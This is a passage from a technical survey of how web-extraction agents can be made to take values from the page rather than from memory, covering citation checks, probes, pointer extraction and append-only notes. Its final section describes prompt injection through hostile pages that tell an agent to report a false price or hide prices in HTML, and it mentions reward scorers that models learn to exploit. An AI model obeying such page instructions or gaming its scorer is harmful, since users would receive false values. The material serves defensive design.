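Many agents attach a link or a quotation to each fact, but this doesn't prove where the fact came from, because a model can settle on an answer first and then look for a passage to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They tested for it by copying statements from a model's own answer into other documents and asking the question again. They took it as a sign that the model was matching words if it cited a document that contained the statement only because they had put it there.

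Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller open models and added a control. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

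The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The test used only passages the model hadn't cited for the claim before, so the model would never have cited the altered passage without the added words.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None of the three did better than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web-based set. This isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on the citations. For a fair comparison, every model got the same five passages and couldn't search, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

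The model may have cited the altered passage because it was clumsily following its instructions to answer only from the passages, and that passage does contain some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but didn't check by hand how often it applied. The test also shows only that a citation is easy to move, not whether the model knew from training that Ledger played the Joker.

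Edited passages give more direct evidence of whether an answer came from memory. In the four largest models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89–100% of the answers from memory came with a citation, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a model took its answer from the page.

The researchers also found that automatic support checks couldn't tell the two groups apart. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true for ordinary pages, but in this experiment they had replaced the original value, so none of the passages Qwen2.5-7B cited contained the value it gave from memory. A checker that compared the two values would have found the contradiction, so the checks failed partly because these particular checkers were weak.

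### Signals inside the model

A probe is a small classifier meant to detect a remembered fact as the model writes it, without a second run. It uses the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

To train a probe on a model's hidden states, researchers need answers whose origin they already know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, produced such answers from Wikipedia. They first tested whether a model could name a person, place or other item without seeing the passage about it. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to remember it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. They then recorded the model's hidden states while it completed a sentence with the name.

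The best probes scored about 0.95 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on remembered and read names and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording revealed some of the answers but far from all. On two other question sets, the probes were 92–99% accurate.

The probe's training examples leave out the difficult case, in which a fact is both on the page and in the model's memory, such as when the museum's page lists a $25 price that the model has also memorized. In training, the names recalled from memory never appeared in the passage, and the model had not memorized any of the names that did. The probe may therefore have learned to detect only whether a name was in the input, or whether the model had memorized it. The probe also beat an earlier one on questions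 where the text contradicted the model's memory, which suggests that it detects more than familiarity, but the two sources still gave different answers in those cases.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a model's output probabilities could show if a fact came from the supplied passages or from memory. Their best signals, which compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages, had an average AUROC of about 0.79. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC fell to 0.65 for facts the model had already learned in training. Signals based only on predictions with the passages present did no better than chance on five of the six models. The researchers conclude that their method detects what a model has learned rather than what it used to answer.

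They also tried flagging the answers that seemed most likely to have come from memory. At best, 45% of the flags were correct, so a user who followed them would check more answers that came from the page than answers that came from memory. That might be acceptable if missing a remembered fact were much worse than an unnecessary check, as it could be for a drug dose.

Hidden states might contain information that the output probabilities don't, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test them. An edited-page test could supply the missing examples. Researchers would record the hidden states on the original page, where the page and the memory agree, and use the model's answer on the edited copy as the label. They would need a model whose internals they can inspect, which rules out many of the models behind commercial web agents. They would also need to include prices and dates, because Brink and colleagues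 left numbers out of their data.

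## Designing extraction so that facts come from the page

Tests that use closed-book questions and edited pages detect remembered facts after an agent has reported them. A harness can prevent the agent from reporting some of these facts by limiting what the model may write at the extraction step.

### Pointing to a value instead of writing it

The strictest method is to have the model choose the element that contains the value and have ordinary code copy the text. Suppose the harness numbers the elements of a museum's page, and element 41 is "Adults $30". The model outputs "41", and the code returns "Adults $30". Even if the model learned a price of $25 in training, the answer contains the page's current price.

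Stagehand, a browser automation tool, takes links and image links from the page. The model selects an ID, and the software looks up the matching web address. For other data, such as prices, the documentation describes only a check that the result has the right form, which a price recalled from training data would also pass.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that links a model's answer to passages in supplied text. The software splits the text into sentences and returns each cited passage with its exact position. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would point to valid positions in the text. But the model still writes the extracted value itself, so a program has to check that the value agrees with the cited passage. In the documentation's example, the model answers "green" and cites "The grass is green". A developer also has to check that each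 extracted field has a citation, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee one.

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a model to extract answers from hospital guidelines. The model either copied out the relevant sentences or returned line numbers from a numbered copy of the guideline, and a program fetched those lines. Line numbers worked better than copying with both large and small models, and the answers retained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. Line numbers worked best in documents laid out like protocols. A price list is closer to that layout than an article is.

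Another of their setups shows why copied text doesn't settle where an answer came from. One model call drafted an answer from memory, and a second picked guideline sentences that supported or corrected the draft. The final wording came from the guideline, but the draft could influence which sentences the second call picked.

*AXE* (2026) also starts from the model's answer. A program then searches the page for the element that best matches the answer, using shared words and similar spelling. A remembered "Adults $25" would probably match the line "Adults $30", which would correct the error. A bare "$25" might instead match the $26 price of a mug.

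### How pointers fail

A model can point to the wrong element. If it answers "42" and element 42 is "Seniors $22", the code will copy the senior price exactly. Returning the label with the price at least makes the mistake visible.

Some tools have the model write an XPath, which is a path to an element in the page's code. The feedback prompt in *XPath Agent* (2025) covers paths that miss part of the target, pick up too much, or have invalid grammar. The tool also forbids the model from putting the target value in the path. This rule presumably helps the path work on other pages, and it also prevents the model from searching for the $25 it remembers.

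Short IDs are probably safer than paths. In *NEXT-EVAL*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better at copying element addresses than at working them out from HTML. In *WebDART* (2025), small layout changes often broke code that a model wrote to search accessibility trees. The researchers had a model extract the fields directly instead, which gives up the guarantee that the value is on the page. An ID only has to work on the page the model is reading, so later redesigns don't matter.

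Pointers to text don't help when the price is part of an image, or on the sites Han found with custom fonts, where the code would copy rarely used characters instead of digits. The model could point to a region of the screenshot instead, and a separate model that isn't given the question could transcribe it. The transcription could still be wrong, but the harness could save the region for a person to check.

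### Quoting the page before giving the value

If the model has to write the value, the harness can require it to copy the relevant line from the page first. A model produces text from beginning to end, so a line copied after the value can't influence it and can only justify it.

Suppose the museum's page has a line with extra spaces, and the agent returns this:

- Quotation: "Adults (18+) $30.00 from 1 Oct 2026"
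- Price: 30 USD
- Valid from: 2026-10-01

A program can check the output against the page text saved at that step. It first normalizes both texts by removing formatting differences that don't affect the meaning.

| Check | What the program compares | After normalization | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation is on the page | The page's line, with extra spaces, and the quotation | `adults (18+) $30.00 from 1 oct 2026` in both | Match |
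| The price is in the quotation | `$30.00` and `30 USD` | 30.00 US dollars in both | Match |
| The date is in the quotation | `1 Oct 2026` and `2026-10-01` | Year 2026, month 10, day 1 in both | Match |
| The line is about adults | `Adults (18+)` and a list of accepted labels | `adults` is on the list | Match |

If the model writes the price it remembers into the quotation, the first check catches the error. If it copies the line correctly but answers $25, the second check catches it. If it quotes the line with the senior price and reports $22, only the last check catches it.

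Normalization can hide errors if it removes too much. For example, deleting all punctuation turns $3.50 into $350. A plain text search can also match the wrong value, since searching for "$30" also finds "$300". Some values are ambiguous without information from outside the line. The dollar sign may mean Canadian dollars, and 03/04/2026 may be in March or April. The program can use the site's country and language settings to interpret such a value, or mark it as undecided.

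Most recent models can easily quote text exactly, but choosing a quotation that is sufficient to support a claim is harder. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and required a word-for-word quotation for every claim. A program checked the quotations, and another model judged whether they supported the claims. The researchers then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. The table shows the results for four of the models, as shares of all their claims.

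| Model | Had a word-for-word quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

The guidelines supported most of Claude Opus 5's claims, but its quotations left out part of that support. A web agent would make the same mistake by quoting "$30" without the word "Adults". Prices probably need less context than clinical advice, so this may happen less often with them. The models in this experiment wrote each claim before its quotation, so the results don't show whether quoting first reduces the number of values recalled from training data.

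Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, which is risky for price lists. If the page has "Adults $30 Seniors $22", the quotation "Adults … $22" would pass, although it attaches the senior price to the adult label.

### Allowing "not found on this page"

A required field pushes the model to supply a value even when the page has no suitable one. Stagehand recommends optional fields for data that may be missing. The prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which has a model extract passages from research papers, specifies an empty list if a document has nothing relevant. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026), a benchmark for extracting information from live websites, similarly instructs the model to return nothing rather than force a match.

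The drawback is that a model may answer "not found" when the value is there. Direct measurements of this problem are hard to find, but two experiments with strict instructions suggest that it can be large. When Ive and colleagues asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, the answers contained less irrelevant material but systematically left out relevant content.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two prompts in *ParamMute* meant to keep Llama-3-8B close to a supplied passage. They used questions on which the model's usual answer was wrong and the passage was right. Averaged over six question sets, the stricter prompt reduced remembered answers from 10.9% to 7.9%, but it also reduced answers that matched the passage from 63.4% to 55.6%. It therefore lost more than two correct answers for every remembered one it removed. The milder prompt reduced remembered answers by 0.9 percentage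 points and matching answers by 1.2. Neither prompt simply gave the model a "not found" option, so these results are only indirect evidence that such an option could also lose correct answers.

To measure the cost, a researcher needs some pages with the value and some without it. Suppose 80 museum pages list a student price and 20 don't (the results are invented):

| Instruction | Pages with a student price | Pages without one |
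|---|---|---|
| Always give a price | 74 right, 6 wrong | 20 wrong |
| "Not found" allowed | 70 right, 2 wrong, 8 "not found" | 3 wrong, 17 "not found" |

The "not found" option loses four correct prices and prevents 21 wrong ones. It would look much worse if every page in the test listed a student price. The harness can recover some of the missed facts by having the agent scroll further or open another page after a "not found". The harness should use a different answer for pages that failed to load, since the agent can't tell what those pages contain.

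### Notes that a later step can't rewrite

An agent can read a value correctly and lose it later if it rewrites its notes at every step. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the most recent canceled order in a shop's records. It correctly noted an order from May 23, but a later rewrite dropped that order and kept older ones, so the agent reported an order from April. Someone who saw only the answer would probably think the agent had misread the list.

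*AMBER* prevents this by making the notes append-only. At each step, the model chooses an action and then writes a new note, before seeing the action's result. The software adds the note to the earlier ones, and the model can't change or delete any of them. The next step's input contains the task, the current page and all the notes, but no earlier pages or reasoning.

Savadikar and colleagues trained agents with different kinds of history and tested them on WebArena Lite, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, forum and map sites. The table shows the average success rate over five runs.

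| What the agent carries forward | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Past reasoning and actions | 28.4% | 44.6% |
| Notes it rewrites | 32.8% | 46.8% |
| Append-only notes | 36.9% | 48.8% |

The append-only rule has a modest advantage over rewritten notes, especially for the larger model, whose results varied by a few points between runs. Training the 9B model on better examples of rewritten notes raised its score from 32.8% to 35.6%, so a model can learn to keep most of the information it needs. The append-only rule keeps that information without the extra training data. The experiment measured completed tasks, and the researchers give examples of lost facts but no count.

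Training also matters with append-only notes. Before training, the 9B model completed 34.2% of tasks with its full history but only 21.8% with its own notes. A developer who adds such notes to an existing agent may want to also keep some recent pages in the input.

Append-only notes also preserve errors, such as the wrong price in *WebGym*'s notes. Savadikar and colleagues found that models sometimes invented things in their notes under either system. In one successful *AMBER* run, the notes still described a forum post as not yet upvoted after the page showed that it was.

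If each note has a date and a source, the agent can correct an error without hiding it. Suppose it noted $30 at step 7 and later learns that this is the weekday price. It can add "Step 12, October 7, 14:06: the $30 from step 7 applies on weekdays; weekends are $34; see screenshot 12". The harness can reject any correction that doesn't cite a new observation, so the agent can't replace the $30 with a $25 remembered from training just because $25 seems more plausible.

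### Rewarding values that a program has compared

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If the scorer gives credit for things an answer doesn't contain, the model learns to exploit that.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce this problem for questions about images. They split each task into criteria. When a criterion has a definite value, such as a time or a number, one model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the reference. The extracting model doesn't see the reference, so it can't copy the correct value, and it doesn't see the image, so it can't work out the answer itself. Another model call judges the criteria that a program can't check.

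The researchers tested the scorer on responses that discussed a problem but never gave a final answer. It wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of cases. The rate rose to 15.7% when the model had access to the references and to 15.1% without the program's comparison. On responses written to fool it, the scorer gave undeserved credit in 18% of cases.

This training raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. Much of the improvement was in math. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents and is closer to collecting facts from pages, the new method raised the score only from 94.5 to about 95, roughly the same as the ordinary method.

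The program compares the answer with a reference rather than with the image. If it did the same for web pages, an agent that answered $25 from memory would get the full reward whenever $25 was correct. Training on edited pages, with the edited value as the reference, would prevent this, because the remembered value would no longer match.

### Weakening stored knowledge

Huang and colleagues instead reduce the influence of remembered facts inside the model. They focus on feed-forward layers, the parts of a language model that earlier research associates with stored facts. In Llama-3-8B, some of these layers were more active when the model's answer contradicted the passage. The researchers chose the eight layers with the largest difference and scaled down their output:

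new output = λ × normal output

A λ of 1 leaves a layer unchanged. The researchers got the best results with a λ of 0, which switches the layer off.

They then trained the model on questions with passages. Part of the training penalizes the model unless the passage makes the correct answer sufficiently more likely than it was without the passage:

penalty = max(0, margin − log P(answer given question and passage) + log P(answer given question alone))

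The table shows averages over the same six question sets as in the prompt test.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Answer matches the passage | Answer matches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Layers switched off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training, no layers switched off | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Either change alone produces most of the effect, and combining them adds little. Switching off ten or more layers sharply reduced the number of answers that matched the passage, so those layers evidently do more than store facts. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers using commercial models through an API don't have.

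### When the page is false or hostile

A model trained to follow the page may also follow it when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues tested their method on ConFiQA, which uses passages altered to contradict known facts. On its basic question-answering set, the share of answers that matched the false passage rose from 26% to 81%. This is a success on the benchmark, which measures whether a model follows the text it receives, but the same change would harm a user who wants to know the truth.

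Even ordinary retrieved text can mislead a model. Hong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CC-VQA*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 questions about images. Adding retrieved articles raised its accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, but also caused errors on 10.5% of the questions the model had answered correctly without them.

One method makes disagreements between what the model remembers and what it reads explicit by having the model write out its memory as a separate passage. The model then identifies the visual details that each passage relies on and uses the image to help decide between the passages. The full method improved accuracy by 3.3 to 6.4 points over existing methods.

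For extraction, this would let the model's memory influence the value recorded for the page. Storing the remembered value in a separate field would be safer, if that field can trigger a warning but can't replace the page's value. The agent could then report, "The page lists $30; an earlier price may have been $25." The user, or another step that consults more sources, can decide whether the page is right.

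A hostile page may also contain instructions for the agent, such as an order to report a different price. The ConFiQA passages contain false facts, not instructions, so they don't show whether a model trained to follow the page is also more likely to obey such orders. Savadikar and colleagues warn that hostile text can persist in append-only notes and may influence every later step.

Pointers limit the damage a hostile page can do if the harness passes on only the selected value. The page can still show a false price, but it can't insert instructions into the notes through a field that accepts only a dollar amount. The harness should also restrict pointers to elements visible to visitors, because a hostile site can hide a false price in its HTML where agents will read it.
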